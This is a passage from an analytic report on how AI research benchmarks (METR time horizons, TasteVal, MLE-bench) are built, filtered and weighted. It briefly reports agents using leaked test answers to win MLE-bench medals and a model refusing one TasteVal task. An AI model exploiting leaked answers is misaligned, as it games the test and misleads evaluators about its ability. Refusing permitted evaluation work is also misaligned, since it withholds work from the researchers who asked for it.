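| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

The 16-hour task is eight times as long as the two-hour one but looks less than three times as long. If METR labelled all its tasks this way, a model that could succeed at eight-hour tasks half the time would appear to have a horizon of about four hours. Steady doubling would also look like a slowdown, since true horizons of 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours would appear as roughly 1.9, 3.1, 4.3 and 5.2. The original study acknowledges that conditioning on success probably understates how well models perform and how fast they improve.

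Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, can use the failed attempts. If a person stops after eight hours without finishing, the method records only that the task takes them more than eight hours. Suppose two people finish a task in 3 and 5 hours and two others stop at 8 hours without finishing. The successes alone give a geometric mean of 3.9 hours. If the chance of finishing in the next hour is constant, the best estimate of that chance is the number of successes divided by the total hours worked, or 2/24. Half of all people would then finish within 8.3 hours, more than twice the recorded length. In a January 2026 note, one of the study's main authors at METR confirms that survival analysis would increase the measured lengths.

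Survival analysis assumes that a person who stopped would otherwise have progressed like everyone else still working. That is reasonable for someone interrupted by a phone call, so the analysis can include that attempt. It is less reasonable for a person without the right expertise, who might never have finished, and counting that attempt would exaggerate how long a qualified expert needs. Counting people who quit because they were stuck would underestimate that time, since they probably had further to go than those who carried on. The method doesn't fit a wrong guess after ten minutes at all. METR would need to know why each attempt failed, and its March analysis lists failed attempts among the things it has not yet modelled.

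### The human time horizon

METR also applied the curve to its own contractors, counting their failures as it counts a model's. This gave a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours, though one might expect about eight, since METR paid the contractors for up to eight hours per task. METR considers the result artificially low because so many failures came from the pay scheme.

Whether o3 appears to be ahead of the contractors depends on which of these two figures is used. o3, the best model in the study, had a horizon of 110 minutes, which is less than a quarter of eight hours but about 20% longer than the contractors' measured horizon. Reading "110 minutes" as the amount of human work that o3 can replace assumes that the human always succeeds, while o3 succeeds only half the time. The 1.5-hour figure applies the same standard to both, but it also treats contractors' failures from boredom as a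 lack of ability. The fair value probably lies between the two figures, but the published data don't show where.

Other errors in the task lengths have the opposite effect. Human times are noisy, so the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include some that are really shorter, another case of regression to the mean. In its March analysis, METR tried to correct for this noise by adding more and extrapolating back to estimate the result without any. This lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR warns that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

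The contractors were also new to the code they worked on. On a handful of real problems from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR therefore warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current measurements, that its task lengths probably overestimate the time an expert would need in an ordinary job. Whether a recorded length is too short or too long depends partly on whose working time it is meant to represent.

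### Recalculating with measured times only

When nobody completes a task under timed conditions, METR keeps the task and estimates its length. This avoids the distortion in the 100-task example, where such tasks disappear, but it makes the results depend on the estimates. The original study estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks. abstractapplic (2025), a pseudonymous contributor of one of METR's tasks, distrusted these figures in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The contributor had to recruit a tester for the task, and METR paid both of them more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

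To test how much the estimated human times mattered, abstractapplic reproduced METR's trend and then recalculated it using only tasks with measured times. The projections barely changed. The trend across all models still pointed to AI completing month-long tasks before 2030, and the trend since GPT-4o still pointed to 2028.

One explanation is that METR's estimates were good. Another, which abstractapplic also suggests, is that most of the estimated tasks were so hard that no model ever solved them. If a model with a one-hour horizon fails a task, the fitted curve is nearly the same whether the task is labeled 10 hours or 18, because the curve predicts failure at both lengths.

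The second explanation implies that the result won't hold for stronger models. Once a model starts to solve tasks with estimated times, those estimates determine its horizon. By abstractapplic's reasoning, measured times, which belong mostly to easier tasks, are probably too low, while estimated times, which belong mostly to harder tasks, may be too high. A model that moves from the measured tasks to the estimated ones would then seem to improve faster than it did.

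METR's current suite is more exposed to this problem. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. Keeping only tasks that a timed person had completed would therefore remove the other 26. Even a twofold error in the lengths of the longest tasks would change the slope of the long-run trend only slightly, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. The January note expresses less confidence about recent growth and reports a colleague's warning that errors in the longest tasks could distort the apparent acceleration during 2025.

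Better human data would be expensive. In a reply to abstractapplic, Thomas Kwa, the study's lead author, puts the cost of the timed human attempts at more than $150,000.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, has only eight tasks, but people attempted all of them under the same conditions as the models. The researcher, human or model, describes each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports back. This setup is meant to keep the researcher's coding ability from affecting the result. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time.

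The tasks are secret, but the benchmark's creators describe one they left out. In that task, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on the selection predicts good text as well as possible.

TasteVal's expert-success filter is one of its six criteria for tasks. A human expert must be able to far exceed a naive baseline within 40 H100-hours, where the naive baseline is a deliberately weak solution that takes no research skill. The other criteria require that no solution exists online, that the best possible score is far above expert level, and that tasks are realistic, varied and scored on a continuous scale. Each candidate passes through three reviews:

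1. The creators compare the written specification with the criteria before they build the task.
2. They inspect trial runs by agents for grading errors, technical faults, broken rules and scores near the ceiling.
3. A person tries to cheat the scoring code and then solves the task.

A task that fails a review is revised or discarded. The reviews can remove tasks that are too easy for agents (through the trial runs) or too hard for people (through the human attempt). Jaffe and Sherburn don't report how many tasks were discarded, and without scores on those tasks, nobody can calculate how much the reviews changed the gap.

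The human baseline came from 24 experts with research experience related to the tasks, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert was paid to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the standard for the models. Each model made six attempts per task.

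The main result is a compute multiplier, which is the GPU time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the GPU time the model needs. If the model reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours and the expert took 40, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares final scores regardless of speed, on a scale where the naive baseline is 0 and the best expert is 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
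|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest compute multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The same runs give very different rates of progress depending on the measure. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 3.0 months since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, or 16-fold a year. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, or about 1.8-fold a year, with no significant change in that rate. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the apparent improvement is about eightfold by compute and 1.6-fold by final score.

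The two measures diverge because progress slows late in a run, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. A multiplier of 2.3 means matching the expert after about 17 of the 40 hours, and the remaining 23 hours raise the final score by only 14%. Both trends are correct, but the slower one shows how much better the finished research is.

With so few tasks, dropping even one can change the overall score substantially. Multipliers on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, and the overall score is their geometric mean. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, so its score comes from seven. Restoring one discarded task on which its multiplier was 0.1 would lower the mean from 2.3 to about 1.6. Restoring three such tasks would lower it to 0.9 and put the experts ahead. Experts may also have made little progress on some discarded tasks, which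 would have made their results easy to beat. If the model had been ten times as efficient as the experts on one discarded task, restoring that task would raise the mean to 2.8.

Jaffe and Sherburn could check the effect of the refused task because they had the other models' scores on it. When they rescored every model and the experts on the same seven tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.25.

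### How the best of several attempts raises the bar

A model's TasteVal score is the average of its six runs, while the human score is the best of at least two attempts. TasteVal has 24 experts for eight tasks, an average of three per task. Suppose experts' scores on a task are normally distributed with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of two attempts would then average 91, and the best of three would average 97. A model that averages 90 is 10 points ahead of a typical expert but 7 points behind the best of three. This model would pass under RE-Bench's scoring, because METR sets the pass mark at the average of the human attempts.

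The compute multiplier also makes the human baseline harder to beat. For every score, Jaffe and Sherburn use the least GPU time that any expert needed to reach it. If one expert starts fast and stalls while another starts slowly and finishes higher, the baseline combines the fast start with the higher finish, a combination neither expert achieved.

The size of this effect depends on how much experts differ. If the time experts need to reach a given score varies as much as it did among METR's contractors, the fastest of three takes about half as long as a typical expert. Claude Opus 4.8's multiplier of 0.84 against the fastest would then correspond to about 1.6 against a typical expert, and Claude Opus 5.5's 2.3 to about 4.4. With a doubling time of 3.0 months, models would match the fastest of three experts about three months after matching a typical one. The doubling time would not change,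 because comparing models with the fastest expert instead of a typical one divides every model's multiplier by the same factor.

Using the best attempt reduces the influence of people who were poorly suited to the task or lost interest, the same problem that led METR to discard failures. It also comes closer to the standard that matters to a laboratory, which would give the problem to one of its best researchers. But the best result also depends on how many experts the evaluators could afford to recruit. If one benchmark has two experts per task and another has six, the second will show a larger gap between experts and models even if both are equally good in the two benchmarks.

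Comparing one model run with the best of three experts is a strict test of the model, because the experts have three attempts to the model's one and cost far more. An expert run on TasteVal cost about 32 times as much as a run by Claude Opus 5.5, so an evaluator could buy nearly a hundred model runs for the price of three experts. Letting the model also keep the best of three runs would equalize the number of attempts but not the cost.

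### When people run out of time

An expert may fail a task because the time budget is too small, even if, given more time, people would do far better than models. Suppose a pool has 100 tasks. Sixty fit the budget, and experts solve 90% of these while an agent solves 80%. The other 40 are long projects that no expert finishes within the budget, but the agent works faster and solves 20% of them. Given several more weeks, experts would solve 70% of the long projects, and the agent would still solve 20%.

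| Tasks and time allowed | Experts | Agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, within the budget | 54% | 56% | −2 |
| Short tasks only | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| All tasks, with enough time | 82% | 56% | 26 |

An expert-success filter removes the 40 long projects and leaves a gap of 10 points. That gap is too large as a measure of who does more within the budget, and too small as a measure of who does better research with enough time. The filter widened the gap in the opening example but shrinks it here, because the experts failed for lack of time rather than ability.

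METR found some evidence that people do better relative to AI agents on larger projects. In July 2026 it introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which spending on a human starts to yield more improvement than spending the same amount on an AI agent. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR measured it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the record by about 1% and 1.5%, respectively.

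On the four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts for less money. The NanoGPT result would suggest that the experts should win, because an expert run on TasteVal costs well above $3,300. Part of the difference may be that Opus 5.5 is newer than the models METR tested, and part may be the choice of tasks. METR's agents started from a program that volunteers had already improved 78 times, and an expert needs about 16 hours to speed it up by 1%. A task like that would probably fail TasteVal's requirement that an expert far exceed the starting point within 40 GPU-hours. The requirement favours problems where large improvements are still easy to find.

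Jaffe and Sherburn found no sign that the experts were catching up within the 40-hour limit. When they recalculated the results as if every run had stopped earlier, Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for every budget from 10 to 40 hours. They also found no clear evidence that a larger GPU budget would let the experts overtake the models. These results count against the idea that people always win if they have more time. But they cover only tasks on which a person could make good progress within 40 hours, so they don't show what happens on the projects that the criterion excludes.

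Tasks without a clear score may be another area where people lead. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's next round of measurements, published in November 2026. The new suite includes more open-ended work, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. A filter that requires an expert to pass an automatic test within a fixed time would tend to exclude such work, whether people or models are better at it.

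Jaffe and Sherburn tried a milder version of this on four of their tasks by hiding the scoring method and the validation data, so that models had to work out what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, although with only four tasks neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, and their results would probably have fallen too if the scores had been hidden.

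## Sorting tasks into complexity tiers

Builders can give each task a complexity tier, a label such as low, medium or high for its expected difficulty, instead of dropping easy or hard tasks. But people often report only one tier or give some tiers extra weight, and either choice can change a score as much as filtering does.

### Three ways to assign a tier

Evaluation builders can sort tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them. This time roughly indicates how much work an agent could save. It also helps predict success when task lengths vary widely, since the agents METR tested fail more often as tasks grow from seconds to hours. It is a much weaker predictor for tasks of similar length. For example, a person might need three hours to write routine code that loads awkward data files, or three hours to find out why a model doesn't learn. An agent can write the loading code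 in minutes but may fail to diagnose the model.

Past results are usually a better guide to how a similar agent will do next. But they don't show why an agent failed, so a task with a broken grader looks the same as a hard one. Labels based on past results also go out of date as agents improve, and when only a few runs are recorded, luck can put a task in the wrong tier.

A third way to sort tasks is by autonomy, or how much the agent must decide for itself, as AARRI-Bench does with its autonomy levels. Autonomy predicts how much supervision an agent will need, but not how often it will succeed. For example, an agent may easily write an acceptable plan for a vague question but fail to beat 2,000 teams at a precisely defined prediction problem. Still, more autonomy probably makes any given task harder, as the TasteVal runs with hidden scoring weakly suggest.

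*BuggyMLE* (2026) builds difficulty into its tasks instead of estimating it. It starts with clean code for each of 22 data-science competitions, inserts many bugs, and then undoes them one at a time, saving the versions with 10, 5 and 1 harmful bugs left. The ten-bug version of a competition contains every bug in the five-bug version, so it is almost certainly harder. But the bug counts don't put different competitions on one scale, since even the fully repaired code doesn't beat the median human team on 11 of the 22.

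### How MLE-bench set its tiers

MLE-bench, OpenAI's suite of data-science competitions, sorts its tasks into tiers based on human time. The tasks come from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions on hidden test data. Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed competitions and excluded those run by community members, which Kaggle checks less strictly, leaving 586. They screened these by hand for relevance to modern machine learning, clear instructions and a metric they could compute themselves, and kept 75. None of their nine published criteria concerns how well agents perform.

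Chan and colleagues then estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a "sensible solution", excluding model training time. The 22 Low tasks should take under 2 hours, the 38 Medium tasks 2 to 10 hours, and the 15 High tasks more than 10. The estimates assume an engineer with today's tools, which make some old competitions easier, and Chan and colleagues expected that they might have to revise the estimates. A High label doesn't mean that a task requires more autonomy, because they chose competitions with clean data and clear goals for every tier.

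A competition's tier depends on the time needed for a sensible solution, but the main score is the share of attempts that would have won at least a bronze medal against the original human teams. Bronze goes to the top 40% of teams in a competition with fewer than 250 teams, to the top 100 teams if there are 250 to 999, and to the top 10% if there are 1,000 or more. Kaggle varies the cut-off so that a medal should reflect a similar achievement across competitions, but a much larger share of teams still wins bronze in small competitions.

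This matters because competition size may differ between tiers. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of teams for ten of the competitions. Four of the six Low competitions had fewer than 250 teams, while all four Medium competitions had more than 1,000. A team drawn at random would have won a medal 32% of the time in the six Low competitions and 10% of the time in the four Medium ones.

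### How well the labels predicted medals

The best agent at the benchmark's release was OpenAI's o1-preview model running in AIDE, a program that drafts, tests and improves many solutions. On the public leaderboard, it earned medals in 35.9% of attempts at Low tasks, 8.5% at Medium tasks and 11.7% at High tasks. Chan and colleagues published slightly different figures (34.3%, 8.8% and 10.0%), but the tiers rank the same way. Tasks that should take a person more than ten hours were therefore no harder for this agent than tasks that should take two to ten hours.

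The Low label has been more reliable. All 26 leaderboard entries did best on Low tasks, but eight did better on High than on Medium. Those eight all date from before mid-November 2025, and every entry since then did better on Medium.

A few tasks could account for the early reversal. On the 15 High tasks, o1-preview's rate of 11.7% works out to fewer than two medals per run through the tier. With one fewer medal per run, it would have scored 5% on High, below its Medium score.

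The medal rule may also explain much of the difference between Low and Medium. The rates of 35.9% and 8.5% are close to the 32% and 10% a random team would have achieved on the ten competitions Tam and colleagues list. If those ten are typical, Medium tasks may have looked hard mainly because medals were scarcer. But o1-preview was not as good as a typical team, since it beat the median team in only 29% of its attempts.

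### The jump in each tier

In February 2026, MLEvolve, an agent from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, reached 80.3% on the Low tier, 57.9% on Medium and 42.2% on High. The table compares it with o1-preview in AIDE on four scales.

| Tier | o1-preview in AIDE | MLEvolve | Jump in points | Ratio | Jump in log-odds | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
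| Low | 35.9% | 80.3% | 44 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 69% |
| Medium | 8.5% | 57.9% | 49 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 54% |
| High | 11.7% | 42.2% | 31 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 35% |

On the Low tier, for example, the odds of a medal rose from 0.56 (0.359/0.641) to 4.08 (0.803/0.197), an increase of 2.0 in natural log-odds.

The Medium tier improved the most in percentage points, as a ratio and in log-odds, but Low had the largest proportional drop in failures. Low improved more than High in points and log-odds but less as a ratio, because a score that starts at 35.9% can't grow more than 2.8-fold. The only ranking that holds on all four measures is that Medium improved more than High.

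Even that comparison depends on few tasks. If MLEvolve had won three more High medals per sweep, the gain on High would have been 51 points, larger than the gain on Medium. *Praxist* (2026) reports tier results for another agent from a single sweep of the 75 tasks, so one lucky medal changes that agent's High score by 6.7 points.

Log-odds make gains from different starting points comparable only if the tasks within a tier are about equally hard. Suppose an agent solves every task in a uniform tier 20% of the time. In a mixed tier, it solves a fifth of the tasks 90% of the time and the rest 2.5% of the time, which also averages 20%. If the agent improves by two log-odds units on every task, its average rises to 65% in the uniform tier but only to 32% in the mixed one. The mixed tier's averages would then show an improvement of about 0.65 units instead of two.

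The High tier seems to be mixed in this way. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan et al., 2026) reports a newer version of the agent that won seven High medals in each of three runs. If the agent had the same chance of a medal on each of the 15 tasks, three identical totals would occur only about one time in 40. More likely, it nearly always wins medals on some High tasks and nearly always fails the others. The smaller log-odds jump on High may therefore partly reflect the spread of difficulty within the tier.

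### Model, harness and hardware

MLEvolve differs from the early agent in both its model and its harness, the software that prompts the model, runs its code and selects what to try next. On the leaderboard, with o1-preview as the model, a harness called R&D-Agent scores 12 points higher than AIDE on Low, less than 1 point higher on Medium and 7 points higher on High. With R&D-Agent as the harness, GPT-5 scores 20, 12 and 4 points higher than o1-preview on the same three tiers, even though it had half as much time.

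The harness still matters with newer models. Du and colleagues compare three other harnesses that all use Gemini 3 Pro. The harnesses score 68% to 79% on the Low tier, 45% to 61% on Medium and 38% to 44% on High.

Time limits and hardware also differ between studies. Chan and colleagues gave each agent 24 hours and an A10 GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, while Du and colleagues used 12 hours and an H200, a far more powerful chip. The jumps in the table are differences between whole systems, and the published results don't show how much of each came from the model.

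Scores have risen since February. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Du and colleagues reached 80.3% on Low, 64.0% on Medium and 46.7% on High, and 65.3% overall. *Pro² Agent* (2026), from November, reports medals on 57 of the 75 tasks (76.0%) in a single run with 48 hours per task. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports medals on 54 tasks (72%), but it counts a task if any of several runs won a medal, and gives its average per run separately. Repeated attempts can make a large difference, as when o1-preview's overall score doubled from 16.9% with one attempt per task to 34.1% with eight.

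### Changing the weights

MLE-bench's overall score gives every task the same weight, so the Low tier counts for 29% of it, Medium for about half and High for 20%. Other weights are just as defensible. Someone interested in how much work an agent could take over might weight tasks by human time, such as 1 hour for Low, 6 for Medium and 15 for High.

| Weights | o1-preview in AIDE | MLEvolve, February | Jump in points | Ratio |
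|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task equal (official) | 17.1% | 61.3% | 44 | 3.6 |
| Every tier equal | 18.7% | 60.1% | 41 | 3.2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 per task | 13.7% | 56.4% | 43 | 4.1 |
| 1, 6 and 15 per task | 11.2% | 51.5% | 40 | 4.6 |
| Low only | 35.9% | 80.3% | 44 | 2.2 |
| High only | 11.7% | 42.2% | 31 | 3.6 |

The weights change the scores much more than they change the jump. The overall jump is a weighted average of the jumps in the three tiers, so it is always between 31 and 49 points. The ratio of the later agent's score to the early agent's varies more, from 2.2 to 4.6, because it depends heavily on the early agent's low scores. A claim that agents became "four times as good" therefore depends partly on the task weights.

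Counting every tier equally gives High extra weight, which also makes the total noisier. One additional High medal then raises the score by 2.2 points, compared with 1.3 points under the official scoring.

### Reporting only the Low tier

A full run of MLE-bench at 24 hours per task takes 1,800 GPU-hours, so Chan and colleagues recommend the Low tier, also called MLE-bench Lite, to anyone without the compute to run all three tiers. Lite takes 528 GPU-hours under the same time limit, but its results can be misleading, as these agents show.

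| Agent and model | Date | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | October 2024 | 35.9% | 8.5% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | September 2025 | 68.2% | 21.1% | 22.2% | 35.1% |
| MLE-STAR-Pro-1.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 68.2% | 34.2% | 33.3% | 44.0% |
| Leeroo, Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 68.2% | 44.7% | 40.0% | 50.7% |
| MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% |
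| MLEvolve, Gemini 3.1 Pro | June 2026 | 80.3% | 64.0% | 46.7% | 65.3% |

Three of the agents have the same Low score, although their overall scores range from 35% to 51%. The best of these Medium scores doubled between September and December 2025, but the Lite results alone show no improvement over that period. The two MLEvolve results also tie on Low, while the newer one leads by 6 points on Medium.

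At the start, o1-preview scored 35.9% on Lite, twice its score on the full suite, which made the agent look much closer to skilled competitors. Over the whole period, medals increased 2.2-fold on Lite, compared with 3.8-fold on the full suite.

Design decisions based on Lite carry the same risk. Du and colleagues tested the main parts of MLEvolve by removing them one at a time on the 22 Low tasks. Without its search method, MLEvolve won 15 medals instead of 18. The result supports the search method on Low tasks, but the method's effect on High tasks could be larger or smaller.

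### Choosing a few tasks from some tiers

Tam and colleagues used ten competitions to compare ways for an agent to remember its earlier attempts. They chose six Low and four Medium tasks for their varied data, and no High ones. They gave each Medium task twice the weight of a Low one because it requires more engineering. If the ten are typical of their tiers, o1-preview in AIDE would score 20% on this weighted mix and the February version of MLEvolve would score 67%, a jump of 47 points instead of 44.

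More seriously, the selection left the strongest model little room to improve. The study scores each task on a scale where 0 is a submission with no useful predictions and 100 is the gold-medal threshold. With the simplest form of memory, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol already averaged 93.2. The best alternative, which keeps a short summary of every attempt and lets the agent reopen the full record, raised the average to 94.7, a gain of 1.6%. The weaker gpt-oss-120b gained 7.9%, from 70.5 to 76.1.

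Most of the difference between the two models' gains from better memory on the MLE-bench tasks was probably a ceiling effect. The study ran the same test on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU code where scores can keep rising, and there the gains were closer, at 8.3% for gpt-6-sol and 10.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Including some High tasks might have revealed a larger gain for the stronger model on MLE-bench.

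Medals can also exaggerate small differences near the ceiling. Tam and colleagues combined their best methods in an agent, MLEvolver (unrelated to MLEvolve), and ran it on Lite with gpt-6-sol. It won 16 medals to AIDE's 13, a lead of 14 percentage points, but its average score on the scale from 0 to 100 was only 1.4% higher. Neither medal count is comparable with leaderboard results, because these agents saw their test score after each of 100 attempts and kept the best. Under MLE-bench's usual rules, an agent can check only whether its submission is valid.

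### Relabelling tasks by agents' results

*AutoMind* (Luo, Ou and colleagues, 2026) re-sorted some of the same competitions. It first dropped every task on which the previous best agent had made no valid submission, the opposite of a filter that keeps the tasks models fail. It then sampled one or two tasks from each category, such as image classification, and used human experience and earlier agents' results to divide the resulting 15 into Easy, Medium and Hard.

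| MLE-bench label | Now Easy | Now Medium | Now Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (6 tasks) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Medium (7 tasks) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| High (2 tasks) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Only 7 of the 15 tasks kept an equivalent label, compared with an average of 5.3 if the new labels were shuffled at random. Both High tasks, on mRNA vaccine breakdown and predicting volcanic eruptions, became Easy. Recognising birds from recordings moved from Low to Medium, and cleaning up scanned documents and predicting taxi fares moved from Low to Hard. If other early agents also found the two High tasks easy, that would explain why several did better on High tasks than on Medium ones.

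AutoMind's own results follow the new order. Running on DeepSeek-V3, it beat 65% of human participants on Easy tasks, 33% on Medium and 26% on Hard. This is weak evidence that the new labels are better, because the labels are partly based on earlier agents' results, and similar agents tend to succeed on the same tasks.

Luo and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 rate each task's complexity from 1 to 5, which produced another order. The bird recordings task shared the highest rating, 4.0, while the scanned documents task was one of three rated 3.5 or lower. The documents task is therefore Low by estimated human time, Hard by past results and among the simplest by DeepSeek-V3's ratings. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports a gold medal on it after 10.5 hours, so agents can do well on the task despite its Hard label.

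The same agent's results show how uneven the Low tier is. It won gold in under two hours for spotting cacti in aerial photographs, but after 12 hours it had no medal for identifying dog breeds or checking catheter positions in X-rays.

*EurekAgent* (2026) divides the 22 Lite tasks, which make up MLE-bench's Low tier, into Easy, Medium and Hard according to the medal rates of earlier agents. It then samples two Easy, two Medium and three Hard tasks. EurekAgent won medals on six of the seven (85.7%), one more than the earlier Famou-Agent 2.0 (71.4%). Because all three Hard tasks are in MLE-bench's Low tier, a reader who saw only the word "Hard" could badly overestimate what the agent had done.

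Comparing new agents with the recorded results that set the tiers also reintroduces regression to the mean, but the effect is probably small here because the builders pooled results from many agents.

### Tasks that are easy for the wrong reason

MLE-bench's maintainers list known problems with 11 of the 75 tasks. Five are Low, five are Medium and one is High. The Low tier, which people most often use alone, has the highest proportion of tasks with known problems, at 23%.

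Four of the 11 tasks leak their answers. One is a Low task on predicting which requests for free pizza succeed. Its files include a field that reveals the outcome, and the maintainers say the benchmark should drop it. Two Medium tasks, on recognising gestures and finding structures in kidney images, and a High task on locating smartphones include test files that give away the answers. An agent that used all four leaks to win medals it would otherwise have missed would gain 4.5 points on Low, 5.3 on Medium, 6.7 on High and 5.3 overall.

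The leaderboard marks entries whose developers disclose that their agent used leaked answers. One of these, Disarray, combines models from three companies and scored 77.8% in February 2026, 16 points more than MLEvolve. The four tasks with leaked answers could account for at most a third of that lead. Disarray leads by 29 points on the High tier, where the only task with leaked answers could account for less than a quarter of the gap.

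Many agents don't seem to have used the pizza leak. With the leaked field, an agent could predict every outcome and score 1.0, but the four models that Du and colleagues tested scored between 0.70 and 0.79. The gold threshold is 0.979, while a score of 0.80 was enough for silver in *Why Solve It Twice?*. This gap suggests that some of the top ten human teams had found the leak. If so, an honest agent might have little chance of gold on this task, while one willing to use the leak would get it easily.

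Tam and colleagues included the pizza task among their ten and left its data unchanged. An agent that raised its score on the task from 0.80 to 1.0 by discovering the leak would add 3 points to its ten-task average, twice the 1.5 points that better memory added for gpt-6-sol.

Other faults change a task's difficulty without revealing answers. A Medium task on the forces between atoms lacks structural data for the test molecules, which makes it harder than the original competition. On three Low tasks, the top and median teams have almost the same score, so a tiny change in score can win or lose a medal. The aerial cactus task is an extreme case. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that 150 teams had a perfect score, so a submission that scores 0.99996 beats about 88% of teams but wins no medal. Instead of medals, *MLE-World* bases its conclusions on the average share of teams that an agent beats, which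 gives partial credit for near misses.

The maintainers have postponed repairing the faulty tasks until a second version of the benchmark, because changing them now would make new scores impossible to compare with those already on the leaderboard. They ask developers to include the faulty tasks in the meantime. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) repairs four of them, including the three Medium and High tasks that leak answers. It changes only the files the agent receives and keeps the original test answers, so the human medal thresholds still apply.

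## How to correct for a filter or avoid one

The cheapest correction is to run the filter model again on the tasks that survived. In the 100-task example, 46 new runs would replace the recorded score of zero with a score of about 30%. They would cost about $13,000 at $282 per run, the average for the best model on TasteVal. Chance would still move the new score by about 6 points either way. New runs don't make the surviving tasks any easier, so the experts would still lead by 34 points, compared with 23 on the whole pool. New runs are also impossible once a company withdraws the filter model.

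Builders can instead leave the filter models out of the ranking, so that nobody mistakes the recorded zero for a measurement. But readers usually want to see those models, which are often among the strongest available. Filtering with older models avoids this problem, but older models solve fewer tasks, so more easy ones stay in the benchmark. Leaving out a filter model also doesn't correct the scores of models with the same pretrained base, which Phang and colleagues found are penalized too.

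### Publishing results for the dropped tasks

Builders who have run a filter already know the filter model's score on the whole pool. In the example, the current model solves about 54 of the 100 candidates during filtering. That count covers every task, so it is an unbiased estimate of the pool score, and builders can publish it without running more evaluations.

Correcting a later model's score requires running that model on at least some of the dropped tasks. The later model would solve about 84% of the 54 dropped tasks and 49% of the 46 survivors, which gives a pool score of 68% when weighted by the number of tasks. A random sample of the dropped tasks is often enough. Running 15 of them would cost about $4,200 at TasteVal's prices, and sampling would add an error of about 5 points to the pool score. Paying one expert to attempt each of the same 15 tasks would cost about $137,000, so builders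 can correct the apparent jump far more cheaply than the AI–human gap.

The published counts of removed tasks should list easy tasks and faulty ones separately. A task with a broken grader doesn't belong in the pool, and putting it back would lower every score.

### Reweighting the surviving tasks

If nobody can run the dropped tasks, weighting the remaining ones can still recover much of what the filter removed. Each remaining task gets a weight of one divided by its chance of passing the filter, so a task that had a one in ten chance represents ten similar tasks in the pool.

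| Group | Tasks left | Chance of surviving | Weight per task | Total weight | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 0.1 | 10 | 40 | 95% |
| Middle | 15 | 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 70% |
| Hard | 27 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 30 | 30% |

The later model's weighted score is 0.4 × 95 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 68%, the same as on the full pool. The same weights give 77% for the experts and 54% for fresh runs of the current model. This restores the original 23-point gap between the experts and the current model, and the original 14-point jump from the current model to the later one.

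Weighting makes the score less precise, because 4 of the 46 tasks carry 40% of the weight. If the later model happens to fail one of those four, its score falls by 10 points. The 46 weighted tasks are about as informative as 20 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights).

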